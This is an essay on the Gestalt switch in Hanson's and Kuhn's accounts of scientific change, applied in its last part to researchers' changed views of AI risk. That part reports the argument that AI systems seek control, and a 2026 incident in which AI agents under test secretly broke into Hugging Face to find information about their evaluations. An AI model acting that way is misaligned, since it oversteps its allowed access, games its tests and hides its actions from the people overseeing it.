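# The Gestalt switch in theories of scientific change and in debates about AI risk

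## What Hanson and Kuhn meant by a switch in seeing

A Gestalt switch is a sudden change in how a person sees a whole figure, although nothing in the figure has changed. (*Gestalt* is German for shape or form; psychologists adopted the word for the organised wholes that people perceive.) The philosopher N. R. Hanson, in 1958, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in 1962, used such switches to explain how scientists come to see familiar things differently. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply the image to people who abruptly changed their minds about AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They also apply it to camps that interpret the same facts about AI in opposing ways.

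The best-known figure of this kind is the duck-rabbit, a drawn head whose two long projections can be seen as a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. It began as a joke in the German humour magazine *Fliegende Blätter*, which printed it on 23 October 1892 with a caption asking which animals most resemble each other. *Harper's Weekly* printed its own version on 19 November, according to MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion*. The American psychologist Joseph Jastrow used the figure in "The Mind's Eye", an 1899 magazine article, to show that seeing depends on the mind and its training as well as on the eye. Ludwig Wittgenstein later drew a bare schematic version in work published with his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). According to Artefacts of Writing's *Wittgenstein's duck-rabbit.2* (2021), he wanted to clarify what he called noticing an aspect. His simpler example was suddenly noticing one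 face's likeness to another: "I see that it has not changed; and yet I see ...". Hanson quotes that remark and develops much of his argument from it.

### Two astronomers at dawn

Hanson (1965) begins *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, with two microbiologists looking at the same stained slide. One sees a clot caused by bad staining, while the other sees a Golgi body, a structure inside the cell. Looking again may not settle the matter, because they disagree about the whole theory of microscopical technique.

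Hanson finds biology too complicated for his purpose, so he imagines Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill at dawn. Kepler believes that the sun stands still and the earth moves, while Brahe believes that the earth is fixed and the sun travels round it. Hanson asks whether they see the same thing in the east.

One reason for answering yes is physiological. The same light reaches both men, passes through normal eyes and forms the same pattern on their retinas. Hanson calls this inference an elementary mistake, because a retinal reaction is a physical state and seeing is an experience. "People, not their eyes, see," he writes. The two men have four retinal images between them, all tiny and upside down, and neither astronomer means any of these when he says he sees the sun. A drunk or distracted man may also fail to see the sun while his retina registers it as usual.

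A better reason for answering yes appeals to experience rather than the retina. Both men are aware of a brilliant yellow-white disc between a patch of blue and a patch of green, and if each sketched it, the sketches could match exactly. According to sense-datum theory, the astronomers share the same data and differ only in the interpretation each then adds. This is the view Hanson most wants to refute, and he uses ambiguous drawings to argue against it.

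Hanson's main example is the reversible cube, a line drawing of a transparent box that the viewer sees now from above and now from below, though the lines do not change. Hanson thinks the viewer is not interpreting the same lines in two ways. Viewers notice themselves seeing a box, but they do not notice a second act of interpreting it. Interpretation also takes time, so a person can be partway through it. Herodotus was at some point halfway through interpreting the Persian wars, but nobody is ever halfway through seeing the cube from above. Finally, a reader can find out whether a historian has interpreted events, but Hanson can think of nothing that would count as evidence that a viewer has interpreted the cube. Someone might reply that the interpretation is instantaneous. Hanson regards instantaneous interpretation, like unconscious inference, as something philosophers invent to protect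 a theory.

Hanson dismisses interpretation too quickly. He shows that the ordinary word "interpret" is a poor fit for how people see the cube, but this doesn't settle what the brain does before anyone is aware of a box. He partly concedes this when he leaves it to psychology to explain why people see a pattern differently, since his own claim is about the concept of seeing.

Hanson says that when the cube reverses, the organisation of its lines and colours changes, though the lines and colours themselves do not. This organisation is not an extra element in the visual field, just as a plot is not an extra detail in a story. It depends on what the viewer knows. Hanson prints an outline of a head that looks like a bird's among drawings of birds and like an antelope's among drawings of antelopes, and he asks whether people who had seen only birds could see the antelope at all. Training can also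 supply the context. A physicist sees an X-ray tube where a baby sees only an assembly of glass and metal, although the physicist is doing nothing more than looking, as the baby is.

Hanson admits that the sun is not a reversible figure. He uses the drawings to show that two people can see different things in the same configuration even though their visual pictures match and neither has added an interpretation. To apply the point to astronomy, he separates two strands in the concept of seeing. "Seeing as" is the way a viewer takes a configuration, as when someone sees the cube as a block of ice. "Seeing that" is the knowledge that comes with it, which takes the form of whole sentences. To see an X-ray tube is to see that it would smash if dropped on stone and that its target will get extremely hot. At dawn Tycho sees that the sun is beginning its daily circuit round the earth, while Kepler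 sees that the earth is turning him back towards a fixed star. Hanson says that both strands are present in observation from the outset, though he does not say that all seeing is seeing as. In his view, an observer does not first take in an optical pattern and then attach a meaning to it.

Hence the phrase that made the chapter famous: seeing is a "theory-laden" undertaking. What observers already know shapes what they observe.

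Hanson's thesis is milder than its reputation, because he insists throughout that Tycho and Kepler also see the same thing. He treats this sameness as a matter of degree. The physicist and the baby share almost nothing except some visual experience of the tube, while the two astronomers share a great deal. For example, neither expects the sun to crack into ice cubes. Disagreement about what is in front of one's eyes can therefore be real and still rest on a lot of shared knowledge.

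The chapter's main figures are the reversible cube, a drawing that shows either an old or a young woman, and the bird-antelope. The duck-rabbit does not appear in its main text, though many retellings base the argument on it. Hanson did use the duck-rabbit in his posthumous textbook, *Perception and Discovery*. In Lund's edition (2018), the chapter *Seeing and Seeing As* refers back to the duck-rabbit and to the drawing of the two women, there called the "wife-mother-in-law".

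### Kuhn's vocabulary

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) cites Hanson's chapter with approval but uses the pictures differently. Hanson mostly compares two observers who disagree, whereas Kuhn wants to describe what happens over time to one scientist and then to a profession, and he needs several terms to do so.

Kuhn first describes a paradigm as an achievement striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* did this for the eighteenth century. It taught that light consists of particles, so physicists looked for the pressure of those particles on solid bodies, which the early wave theorists had not done. Kuhn also uses the word more broadly for everything a scientific community shares: concepts, methods, instruments and standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia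 of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes the narrow sense from the broad one. In both senses, a paradigm defines a community's problems and what counts as solving them.

Before Newton, optics was what Kuhn calls pre-paradigmatic. Several schools competed, each with its favourite phenomena, and every author felt obliged to rebuild the field from its foundations. Authors wrote as much to answer rival schools as to describe nature.

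Normal science is research that extends a paradigm without questioning it. Kuhn compares it to puzzle-solving, because the researcher assumes that a solution exists and takes the blame for failing to find it. An anomaly is a result that the paradigm cannot accommodate, but anomalies seldom make researchers doubt the paradigm. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. Some proposed amending the law of gravitation, but hardly anyone took the proposals seriously, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. A community loses confidence in its paradigm only when important anomalies persist, and that loss of confidence is a crisis. Researchers then disagree about what the paradigm is and start to argue about fundamentals. Shortly before the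 new quantum mechanics of 1925, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli told a friend that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics.

A crisis need not end in revolution, because sometimes normal science solves the problem and sometimes scientists leave it for a later generation. Otherwise, a rival paradigm appears and competes with the old one. Kuhn calls the two paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure by which to compare them point by point. Their supporters apply different standards. Newton's critics held that a theory of motion must explain what causes attraction, while his followers stopped asking for a cause. The two sides also use the same words with different meanings. People who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moves partly meant by "earth" something that stays put. Kuhn also claims that the two sides practise their trades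 in different worlds, though he admits he cannot explain this further.

### From swinging stone to pendulum

Kuhn tries to make sense of that claim in the book's tenth chapter, *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, where he uses the duck-rabbit: "What were ducks in the scientist's world before the revolution are rabbits afterwards." The comparison has since become common. Child, in *Wittgenstein, Seeing-As, and Novelty*, gives its usual form, in which moving from an earth-centred to a sun-centred cosmology is like moving from the duck to the rabbit.

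Kuhn's fullest example is a stone swinging on a string. Aristotelians held that a heavy body moves by its own nature from a higher position to rest at a lower one, so they saw the stone as falling with difficulty, since the string let it reach the bottom only after a long and tortuous motion. A researcher who sees constrained fall will want to know the stone's weight, the height to which someone raised it, the time it takes to come to rest and the resistance of the air. Galileo saw a body that came close to repeating the same motion for ever, and he measured the weight, the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing. The laws of the pendulum are easy to find from those quantities but could not have been found from the Aristotelian's.

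Kuhn judges the Aristotelian description just as accurate as Galileo's, so closer observation alone does not explain the switch. He also notes that Galileo saw more regularity than there is. Galileo reported that the time per swing does not depend on the width of the swing, even for angles as large as 90 degrees, but a pendulum released from 90 degrees takes about 18 per cent longer per swing than one released from a very small angle.

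The example has weaknesses, some of which Kuhn points out himself. The Aristotelians left no discussions of swinging stones, so Kuhn had to reconstruct how they would have seen one. He concedes that this may be "too fanciful" and turns to free fall, about which Aristotle did write. The switch also drew on much older work. Galileo had learned to analyse motion with the impetus theory, a medieval doctrine that a thrown or struck body carries an internal power which keeps it moving. Nicole Oresme had used that theory in the fourteenth century to describe a swinging stone in terms close to Galileo's. If, as Kuhn says, something like a Gestalt switch brought pendulums into existence, scholars took more than two centuries to exploit it.

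Kuhn's astronomical example, the discovery of Uranus, is tidier. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star on at least seventeen occasions where Uranus must have been. One excellent observer saw it on four successive nights in 1769 without noticing that it moved. Twelve years later, William Herschel noticed that it had a disc, found that it moved, and announced that it was a comet. Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet only after months of failed attempts to fit a comet's orbit to it. Astronomers now expected more planets, and in the first half of the nineteenth century they found twenty small ones with standard instruments. But Herschel had built a much better telescope, so his discovery does not quite fit the model of a Gestalt switch, in which the figure stays the same and only the viewer changes.

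Like Hanson, Kuhn rejects the reply that only the interpretation changed, though on different grounds. He grants that scientists constantly interpret data. Galileo could interpret measurements of pendulums, and Aristotle observations of falling stones, because a paradigm had already settled what the data were. Interpretation can therefore refine a paradigm but not correct it. Normal science leads at most to anomalies and crisis, and a crisis ends, in Kuhn's words, through "a relatively sudden and unstructured event like the gestalt switch" rather than through deliberation. Scientists describe this event as scales falling from their eyes or a lightning flash, and sometimes the idea comes in sleep. The insight draws on years of work under the old paradigm, but no chain of inferences connects it to particular results.

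Kuhn is describing here how a new paradigm first occurs to someone. Two chapters later, he gives argument a larger role in explaining how it spreads. For example, French resistance to the wave theory of light collapsed after Augustin Fresnel demonstrated a white spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which his opponent Poisson had derived from the theory to show that it was absurd. Individual scientists convert for all sorts of reasons, a few at a time, and Kuhn reckons that Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death. So even the most sudden switch happens in individuals, and a profession may take a generation to change.

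### Where Kuhn thinks the comparison fails

Kuhn was more careful with the duck-rabbit than many who have borrowed it from him. He says that ambiguous pictures show only that perception can change, not what part paradigms or past experience play in it. For that he turns to experiments with inverting goggles and trick playing cards, but he calls even these only suggestive. They reveal features of perception that could matter in science, but do not demonstrate that a trained researcher's controlled observation shares them.

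A more damaging difference is that, for Kuhn, scientists have no outside standard that could show their vision has switched. A person holding the duck-rabbit can flip it at will, notice that the paper has not changed, and learn to attend to the bare lines. In the card experiment, the experimenter can say which card was really on the table. Without such a standard, nobody could show that a subject's vision had switched. Scientists, Kuhn argues, have no access to nature beyond what they see with their eyes and instruments. If a higher authority existed, it would become their source of data. Scientists also cannot alternate freely between ways of seeing. Physicists did for a time treat light as sometimes a wave and sometimes a particle, but Kuhn counts that period as a crisis, which ended when wave mechanics gave them a single account of light.

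Kuhn also writes that changes of this kind are usually more gradual than the visual flip and almost always irreversible. He is describing training, as when a student learns to see terrain in the lines of a contour map, and the description fits poorly with the lightning flash that ends a crisis. He never says how gradual a change can be and still count as a switch.

Kuhn warns that the parallel with Hanson's bird and antelope "can be misleading", since scientists just see things, rather than seeing them as something else. Kindi (2021), in *Kuhn, the Duck, and the Rabbit*, reads this as placing Kuhn closer to Wittgenstein than to Hanson. For Wittgenstein, seeing-as depends on ordinary seeing and so cannot explain it. Kindi also argues that Kuhn deliberately kept the paradox of a world that changes and stays the same, to unsettle the accepted theory of knowledge. But Kuhn limits the paradox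 by saying that scientists still look at the same world after a revolution, and that most of their instruments and much of their language stay the same.

Someone who has come to accept Copernicus says "I was mistaken" about the moon, rather than "I used to see a planet, but now I see a satellite", because the second statement would imply that the old astronomy had once been right. Kuhn therefore tells historians to look for indirect signs of a switch in what scientists do, and not to expect direct testimony. By that rule, it is unusual for people to report a Gestalt switch of their own, and what they did afterwards is better evidence than their description of the moment.

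### Marks of a Kuhnian switch

Kuhn's text suggests six signs by which an observer could recognise the kind of switch he meant, though he did not list them himself. No single sign is enough, because a sudden change of mind, for example, can also come from losing a bet.

- The change is sudden. Kuhn's wording is "all at once (though not necessarily in an instant)", which allows days of confusion but not a steady drift from doubt to belief.
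- It alters the whole view. Copernicans who stopped calling the sun a planet changed the meaning of "planet" as well, so that the word could still sort the heavenly bodies usefully.
- The data are largely the same before and after. Kuhn quotes the historian Herbert Butterfield on scientists who handle "the same bundle of data as before" within a different framework. A change that merely follows a striking new result fits less well.
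- The person does not go back, and cannot move between the old view and the new one at will.
- No neutral standard decides the matter. Each side uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defence, so that arguments may persuade but cannot compel.
- The change shows in the person's work. Old measurements lose their point and new ones replace them, as when chemists who had come to believe in oxygen stopped running some of the tests they had applied to "dephlogisticated air".

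## What experiments and critics say about the comparison with perception

Kuhn thought that the experiment in Bruner and Postman's *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949) deserved to be much better known outside psychology. They showed playing cards to 28 Harvard and Radcliffe students, after painting some of the cards the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each student saw five cards, one to four of them altered, through a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a precisely timed instant. A card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second. The student reported after every exposure, and two correct reports in a row counted as recognition.

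On average the students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but at a full second they still had not recognised 10.3 per cent of the trick cards. (That is a share of the cards, not of the students.)

Twenty-seven of the 28 participants reported at least one trick card as an ordinary card, for example by calling the red six of spades a six of hearts. Half described the red spades and clubs as an in-between colour, such as purple or olive drab. Sixteen at some point could not make out what a card was at all, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Another called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row.

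Meeting one trick card made the next one easier. The first took 360 milliseconds if no other card had come before it, the second took 230, and a card that followed two or three others took 84. Practice with normal cards did not help. (These can't be plain averages over the same trials as the overall 114, because every student had a first trick card and nobody saw more than four. The trend is safer than the exact values.)

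Kuhn called the experiment "a wonderfully simple and cogent schema for the process of scientific discovery", and he had historical cases that fit it. In 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that their chemical tests on bombarded uranium pointed to barium, which was there because the uranium nucleus had split. They wrote that as chemists they ought to rename the products accordingly, but that as nuclear chemists they could not yet bring themselves to contradict all previous experience in nuclear physics.

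But the card experiment is a poor match for the duck-rabbit. The exposures grew longer, so a student who finally saw a red six of spades had more information than at the start, while someone looking at the duck-rabbit gets nothing new. The student also reached a correct answer, which the duck-rabbit doesn't have. In both respects the experiment resembles the discovery of X-rays or nuclear fission, the kind of event Kuhn was discussing when he introduced it, much more than it resembles a choice between two theories of the same facts.

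Bruner and Postman were also unsure that recognition was sudden. Some students did exclaim things like "Good Lord, what have I been saying?" But the experimenters hesitated to equate this with the flash of insight that the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had described. Students often felt uneasy and confused first, and the experimenters took this as a sign that the old hypothesis was gradually weakening. Sometimes there was no flash, as when a spade looked faintly red, then redder on each trial, until the student called it red.

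Even the idea that people resist the unexpected is less well established than Kuhn assumed. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. It quotes their findings as "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

### Eight days upside down

Kuhn's other, older example is *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image* (1897), in which the psychologist George Stratton described the effects of wearing lenses that turned his view of the world upside down. He was the only subject, and the experiment ran into an eighth day.

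By the seventh day he could pace about his room without noticing any discord in what he saw. This harmony held while his legs were in view but often lapsed when he sat still, because he never saw his own shoulders or scalp through the lenses and went on feeling them in their old places. When he moved a hot iron towards the spot where his left hand would once have been, he felt the hand shrink from it, although the iron was several feet away. He concluded that harmony comes "only after a tedious course of adjustment", and that a person mostly has to suppress the old visual images, since they do not reform themselves.

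Kuhn wrote that the visual field of a person wearing inverting lenses flips over after a period of confusion, but Stratton describes something closer to slow practice with frequent relapses. Later wearers learned within days to ride bicycles and find their way through crowded shops while the world still looked upside down. People can therefore change what they do without changing how they see. Kuhn advised looking for evidence of a switch in a scientist's work, but new habits of work might not come from a new way of seeing. People wearing the lenses also find out within a minute when they have misjudged a stair or a door handle, while supporters of a mistaken theory are usually not corrected so quickly.

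### Viewers whom nobody has told

Books that print the duck-rabbit usually explain that it can be seen in two ways. A scientist before a revolution has had no such warning, so it matters whether people reverse an ambiguous figure when nobody has told them it is ambiguous.

The psychologist Irvin Rock and his colleagues thought that many people do not see ambiguous drawings reverse spontaneously. In *We Don't Need to Know What We See*, Zhang (2022) describes a 1992 study in which Rock and Mitchener showed people such drawings for 30 seconds. Most reported no reversal. After the experimenters explained the alternatives, most saw the figures reverse every four or five seconds.

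However, the same people saw the drawings first uninformed and then informed, so they may have done better the second time partly because they had seen the drawings before. Another flaw would have worked in the opposite direction. Asking someone every few seconds what a drawing looks like hints that the answer could change, so the viewers may not have been entirely uninformed the first time.

In *Seeing reversals in ambiguous images*, Kosegarten and Kose (2014) randomly assigned 190 people to an informed or an uninformed group. The informed people were more likely to see reversals, but some of them missed some reversals, and most of the six ambiguous pictures reversed spontaneously for at least some uninformed people.

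Zhang tried to address both problems. Participants watched an animated sphere of 600 moving dots that can appear to spin either way. The sphere also actually tilted on the screen, and participants had to report which quarter of the screen its front surface was moving towards, so the task made sense even to someone who never suspected an ambiguity. All 472 people in the analysis reported at least one reversal. Over three minutes, the uninformed group averaged 32.9 reversals and the informed group 39.9. The difference is statistically significant but small. A randomly chosen informed participant would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen uninformed one only about 58 times in 100.

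Ninety-four of the uninformed viewers said afterwards that they had not thought the sphere was ambiguous, yet they averaged almost 29 reversals each. Presumably they believed that the sphere itself kept changing direction.

Rock's drawings and Zhang's sphere may be different cases, because seeing a rabbit in a drawing requires knowing what rabbits look like, while seeing a ball of dots spin the other way requires no special knowledge. Theories resemble the drawings in requiring such knowledge, which would make it important for someone to point out the alternative.

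But neither kind of figure is a good model for choosing a theory. Zhang's uninformed viewers switched back and forth between versions about every five and a half seconds. Many researchers attribute such reversals largely to adaptation, in which the visual system's response to the currently dominant version weakens. If scientists changed theories for that sort of reason, evidence would play no part in the change.

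### Seeing and "seeing as"

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of seeing the comparison needs. In *Kuhn, the Duck, and the Rabbit*, Kindi argues that Hanson assimilates scientific observation to "seeing as". This is partly fair, because Hanson uses ambiguous figures to help explain ordinary observation, but he expressly declines to equate observation with "seeing as".

To say that someone sees a drawing as a duck implies that there is a drawing, which can be described without mentioning ducks and which the viewer might have seen differently. Ordinary seeing is different because, as Wittgenstein remarked, nobody at a meal takes the cutlery for cutlery. If Galileo saw a swinging stone *as* a pendulum, an Aristotelian could have seen the same stone as something else, and we return to the old account in which scientists interpret neutral data. Kuhn rejected that account by holding that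 Galileo simply saw a pendulum, and accepted that this makes it hard to say what Galileo and the Aristotelian were both looking at.

The card experiment favours Kuhn's view that scientists simply see things, rather than seeing them as something. A student who was shown a red six of spades and confidently reported a six of hearts was not seeing one card as another. Kuhn would not even say that such students had seen anything other than what they reported. By contrast, people who have learned that a figure is ambiguous know that they are looking at a drawing that can be seen in two ways. So the duck-rabbit, as most readers meet it, illustrates a kind of seeing that Kuhn thought scientists do not do. Holzhey remarks that, given the limits Kuhn himself placed on the comparison, one might wonder why he used the metaphor at all.

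### Illustration, evidence and exemplars

In *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, Bird (2012) says that Hanson used psychology as illustration, so his pictures did not have to prove anything, while Kuhn used it as evidence. Philosophers in the 1960s were not used to arguments that drew philosophical conclusions from laboratory results, and Bird thinks they were hostile to the Gestalt passages without really trying to understand them.

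Kuhn writes that the card experiment fits scientific discovery "either as a metaphor or because it reflects the nature of the mind", and he doesn't say which. The experiment's numbers can support the comparison only if the experiment does reflect how scientists' minds work. In that case all of its findings count, including the slow weakening of the old hypothesis.

Bird sees more promise in another part of Kuhn's book, the exemplar, a solved problem that a field treats as a model for later work. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but still could not do the problems at the end. The difficulty goes away when they see a new problem as like one they have already solved. Experts classify physics problems by the principle needed to solve them, while beginners go by the objects mentioned. Great scientists also solve larger problems by seeing them as like ones already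 solved. Galileo likened a ball rolling down one slope and up another to a pendulum, Huygens modelled a real pendulum on Galileo's ideal one, and Bernoulli modelled the flow of water from a tank on Huygens's pendulum.

Bird compares this skill with an art expert's ability to tell who painted a picture. The judgment feels immediate, but it comes from long study, improves with careful looking, and can fail. Max Friedländer, who attributed paintings at a glance, was right about half the time by later standards.

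This is a better model than the flipping cube because it allows for training and error. It more easily explains why a trained scientist would be slow to see the merits of a new paradigm than why the same scientist would eventually accept it. Thomas Nickles, whom Bird discusses, notes that artificial systems that reason from stored cases usually keep failures as well as successes, whereas Kuhn's exemplars are all successes. Including failures might help explain the change of mind, because a scientist who remembers where the old model failed has a reason to try another.

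### The charge of irrationality

Kuhn's Gestalt passages helped give him a reputation as an enemy of reason. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler complained in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967) that this kind of view makes adopting a theory a matter of intuition, for psychologists to describe. Imre Lakatos, a follower and critic of Karl Popper, wrote in 1970 that Kuhn had made scientific revolutions a matter of mob psychology. The argument can be reconstructed from the duck-rabbit picture. A viewer has no reason for seeing the rabbit instead of the duck. If a change of theory is like that, a scientist has no reason for it either, and only something like fashion or pressure could lead a whole profession to make the change.

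Kuhn replied in a 1969 postscript. As Bird reports, he blamed much of the trouble on readers' failure to understand exemplars. He argued that the knowledge scientists gain from exemplars cannot be reduced to rules but is still "systematic, time tested, and in some sense corrigible". Kuhn also maintained that scientists have good reasons for choosing a theory, but that these reasons work as values. People can share values and still apply them differently, so no procedure forces everyone to make the same choice.

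The postscript also separates persuasion from conversion. Argument may persuade a scientist that a new theory is better, but the scientist may still translate while working with it, as people do when speaking a foreign language. Conversion comes when the scientist notices already thinking in the new language. Kuhn still compared conversion to a Gestalt switch. Reasons make it more likely, but nobody can decide to undergo it.

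In "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" (1977), Kuhn named five of the values scientists share when judging theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Reasonable scientists can disagree about how to apply each value and about which matters most. For example, Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, and consistency with the accepted physics of falling bodies favoured a fixed earth. Which system was simpler depended on the measure, since Copernicus's saved astronomers little calculation but needed less mathematical apparatus to explain the planets' apparent backward loops.

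This is a good answer to Lakatos, but it means the comparison with perception explains less. If scientists accept theories because of evidence and shared values, the switch does not explain their choice. At most, it explains how the subject looks to someone who has accepted the theory or is about to. Mayo (1996) goes further, recasting normal science as testing and arguing that this counts against Kuhn's account of revolutions. Scientists who have spent years learning how their instruments and calculations go wrong keep that knowledge when a rival theory arrives, and both sides can use some of the same checks.

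### A community has no eyes

Kuhn himself came to think that he had misapplied the image of the Gestalt switch. In *The Road Since Structure*, a 1990 address, he recalls how passages in old scientific texts had looked like nonsense until he recovered older meanings of some of their terms. He was a single reader working backwards through changes that others had made over generations.

In other essays from his last years, Kuhn admitted that he had been wrong to apply the experience of a Gestalt switch to whole communities. Saying that a community undergoes one makes a long process sound instantaneous and leaves out the small steps that make it up. A group also has no experiences beyond those of its members, who need not all have the same one. Students, for instance, may learn the new theory without ever having held the old one. He soon became dissatisfied with his later comparison with language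 too, and in the same address he called that metaphor "far too inclusive".

The five values help explain the difference between the individual and the group. Members who weigh them differently will change sides at different times, and Kuhn thought this useful. If everyone waited for the same amount of evidence, nobody would work on a new theory long enough to find that evidence.

Suppose a researcher puts the odds on a theory at 1 to 20, a probability of about 4.8 per cent. Five independent findings follow, each twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, each finding doubles the odds, so all five raise them to 32 to 20. The table shows the probability that this researcher, and two colleagues who start at different odds, assign to the theory after each finding.

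| Findings so far | Starting odds 1 to 5 | Starting odds 1 to 20 | Starting odds 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 28.6% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 28.6% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 44.4% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 61.5% | 24.2% |

If asked only whether the theory is probably true, the middle researcher will say "no" five times and then "yes". This makes the fifth finding look decisive, although it was no stronger than the first. The researcher in the left column changed sides two findings earlier, and the one in the right column will need two more. All three reason in the same way from the same evidence, but they change their minds at different points.

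The example leaves out what mattered most to Kuhn. It assumes that the three researchers agree on how strongly each finding counts, though supporters of rival paradigms may not, and it ignores any change in how the subject looks to them. But it shows that a sudden change of mind is weak evidence of a Gestalt switch. To distinguish a switch from gradual reasoning, somebody would have to ask for the researcher's credence along the way. A gradual reasoner would answer 17 per cent, then 29, then 44, whereas someone heading for a switch might stay near 5 per cent until the day it happened. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced in 2023 that he had changed his mind about the dangers of AI, but the announcement alone was not enough to tell whether he had reasoned his way there gradually or undergone a switch.

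## Researchers' own accounts of changing their minds about AI risk

In the spring of 2023 Hinton told *MIT Technology Review*, "I have suddenly switched my views." Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that Hinton had changed his mind about whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people. Brown writes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had long thought computer models were weaker than the human brain.

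Hinton told *Wired* that three realisations had changed his mind: chatbots understand language, copies of a model can share what they learn, and the algorithm by which they learn may be better than the brain's. Only the first depended mainly on new evidence, the performance of the latest language models. He already knew the second, since engineers had always been able to copy a trained network from one machine to another, but he came to give it more importance. He pointed out that a person who learns quantum mechanics can pass it on only slowly and painfully, whereas one copy of a model can pass on anything it learns to all the others.

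The third realisation is the most like a Gestalt switch. Hinton estimated that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and that the technology behind ChatGPT has between half a trillion and one trillion. Seen as an imitation brain, a neural network is a poor one, with at most a hundredth of the connections. But GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, so Hinton now saw the small number of connections as a sign that the network learned better than a brain does. He called the network "a completely different form of intelligence".

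Hinton's fear came from an argument that Brown also reports. It holds that someone will eventually let AI systems set their own subgoals. Such a system will find it useful to gain control, because control helps with almost any goal, and people will struggle to restrain something cleverer than they are. AI safety researchers had been making this argument for years. Hinton had lacked one premise, that machines would soon be cleverer than people, and once he accepted it, the rest followed by ordinary steps. Kuhn, by contrast, described an insight that no chain of inferences connects to particular results.

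Hinton has not returned to his earlier view of AI. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that humans are "creating alien beings" and have only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). He has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent risk of AI destroying humanity within a few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called that figure "not grounded on science", and Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Hinton sees AI as alien but still thinks humanity will probably survive it, so his way of seeing AI doesn't determine how likely he thinks a disaster is.

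Hinton's public role has changed more than his research. He left Google, partly because of his age, and now hosts a lecture series on AI safety, described in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). He also wants developers to prove that advanced AI is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. But Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) also describes him discussing a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed and ran the experiment in minutes instead of the week it would once have taken. He still tries out algorithms, with help from the kind of system he warns about, whereas Kuhn's chemists gave up some of their old tests after their conversion.

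### Bengio and the wish to be doing good

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He also changed his mind about AI risk in the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and described the experience in a series of essays. The most personal is *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023).

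Bengio had known the arguments for years, partly through his students, but had not taken them seriously enough. One reason was that he expected human-level AI to be a long way off. ChatGPT changed his mind, and he came to think superhuman AI might be five to twenty years away. The other reason was psychological. Researchers want to feel that their work does good, so the idea that it might contribute to a catastrophe is painful to consider and easy to ignore.

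Someone looking at the duck-rabbit doesn't face this second obstacle, because they have no stake in seeing the duck. If Bengio is right about himself, he could follow the argument but had a motive for not dwelling on it. That is a familiar human failing, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of perception. Such a motive can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hinton and Bengio had about as much invested in neural networks as anyone and changed their minds earlier than many colleagues with less to lose.

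His sense of urgency changed too. Bengio said in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping (Witt, 2025, *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*). Of the people discussed here, he changed his work the most. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the evidence, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Most of the industry is building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions, and regards greater independence as progress, whereas Bengio now treats it as the source of the danger. Kuhn told historians to look for this kind of evidence, a change in which problems a scientist thinks worth solving.

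### A shock in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for information about their tests. No human knew they were doing this. Soon afterwards, a writer who works for an AI safety organisation posted *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk.

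The writer's belief in the arguments had varied, although the title suggests that it was constant and only the feeling was new. In 2022 a pessimistic essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, seemed convincing to the writer but not real. After reading more, the writer moved towards moderate views and grew less impressed by Yudkowsky's. While helping to make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the writer found it increasingly silly, and scoffed at the idea that an AI being evaluated in a laboratory would decide to escape. By then the writer put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 15 per cent, based mostly on mood.

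After the break-in, the writer's beliefs changed along with their feelings. The writer now thinks events are heading toward a serious loss of control unless society responds, though a sufficient response still seems to them more likely than not. They also find very short timelines, of six months to two years, more plausible than before.

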